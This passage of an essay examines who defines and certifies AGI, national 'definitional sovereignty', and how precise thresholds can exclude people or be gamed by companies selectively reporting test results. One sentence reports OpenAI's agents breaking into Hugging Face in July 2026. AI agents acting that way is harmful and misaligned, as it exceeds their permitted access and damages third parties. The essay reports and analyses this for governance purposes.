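OpenAI's Charter doesn't specify who decides whether AGI has been achieved, but according to the company's website in 2023, its nonprofit board would decide. This example shows why the audit has to consider more than a definition's text.

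Aguilera Briones also scores the definitions on technical qualities, such as whether independent evaluators could apply them. The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues scores very well on these qualities, but its authors still certify the results, so a precise definition can remain under the control of the people who wrote it. Aguilera Briones also warns that an author's financial interest doesn't prove that a definition is wrong or that the author acted strategically.

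A definition of AGI can have effects before anyone certifies that a system meets it. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) calls companies' definitions political instruments because they influence what observers measure. OpenAI's definition draws attention to economically valuable work, and Google's to cognitive tasks. The paper also suggests that a contractual threshold for AGI can reward delay and shifting definitions, since the parties' incentives change even when the technology doesn't.

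Aguilera Briones uses the term "definitional sovereignty" for a country's capacity to contest a definition made abroad, decide for itself whether a system meets it, and revise it through institutions that answer to the public. A government without that capacity may adopt a foreign index of AI readiness and spend public money on raising its score, even if a higher score requires things the country doesn't need.

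Aguilera Briones's main example is Latin America. Nineteen countries there produce about 6.6% of the world's output but receive about 1.12% of global investment in AI. Few of them could build a leading AI company, but he thinks they could afford analysts who document where an imported definition fails and refuse unsuitable changes. They could also help write shared definitions in international standards bodies.

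One objection is that shared definitions are especially valuable to small countries, because they let companies sell across borders without repeating every test and save governments the expense of writing their own standards. Aguilera Briones accepts this and opposes only definitions that a country can't examine or challenge. He also warns that a national government can be as self-interested as a foreign company. The American order on "super intelligence" fits that warning, since Hindustan Times reports that the order was meant to improve the public's view of AI.

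The investment figures measure how dependent these countries are, but not how much harm imported definitions do. For AGI, the harm so far may be small, because a country that copied the EU's or California's law would import a threshold for training compute, which its officials could understand and change much more easily than a definition of general intelligence. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring and auditing himself, and acknowledges that he would benefit professionally if governments adopted his ideas. Until independent evaluators repeat the audit, it is more useful as a list of questions than as a set of findings.

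### When vagueness is useful

A term can be vague even if nobody is hiding anything. Musser describes AGI as the banner of a small group of researchers during the AI winter of the 1990s, when interest in the field was low. Goertzel recalls that anyone who talked about building thinking machines was regarded as "a nutcase". The researchers needed a name to unite people who used different methods, and a precise test might have excluded some of them before anyone knew which method would work. Biologists also used the word "gene" for decades before they knew what genes were made of.

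Aguilera Briones argues that people who only want to coordinate their work can tolerate a vague term, and that those who want an early warning can tolerate false alarms. His own criteria are for deciding whether a system has met a definition, where vagueness does more damage. The early researchers mostly risked their own time and reputations, whereas a pension fund or government that relies on the same term risks other people's money.

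### The victims of a precise definition

A precise definition can also hurt people, for example by denying help to those harmed by a system just below its threshold. Suppose a government promises retraining grants to displaced workers once an AI scores 95% on the scale by Hendrycks and colleagues. A system with full marks in nine domains and zero in long-term memory storage would score only 90%. It might still replace clerks who handle each case separately, but those clerks would get no grants.

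Thresholds for a single danger have the same weakness. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical for cybersecurity, but Hugging Face still had to deal with the attack. The incident shows that serious harm can occur before a model officially crosses a threshold, though one incident isn't enough to show that the threshold was in the wrong place.

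Companies can also game a precise threshold. Suppose a system's true score is 94%, the threshold is 95%, and random errors in testing follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points. The system then has a 31% chance of passing one test. A company that runs five independent tests and reports only the best result has an 84% chance of passing. If it wanted to avoid a legal duty, it could report only the worst result instead. Using the average of all five tests would reduce the chance of passing to 13%, but the regulator would have to know about every test.

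Even a measure designed in good faith can become outdated. The designers of the ARC tests replaced the first version with a harder one, and Aguilera Briones credits them with doing so openly and giving good reasons. But scores on the two versions aren't comparable. If a contract had set its threshold on the first version, one party might have wanted to keep a test that had become too easy, while the other wanted to switch to a new test that neither had agreed to use.

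The parties could prevent that dispute by naming the version in the contract and agreeing on who may replace it. Workers who miss out on a retraining grant have no such contract to renegotiate, so they need a right to request a review of the threshold, decided by someone other than the AI's developer.
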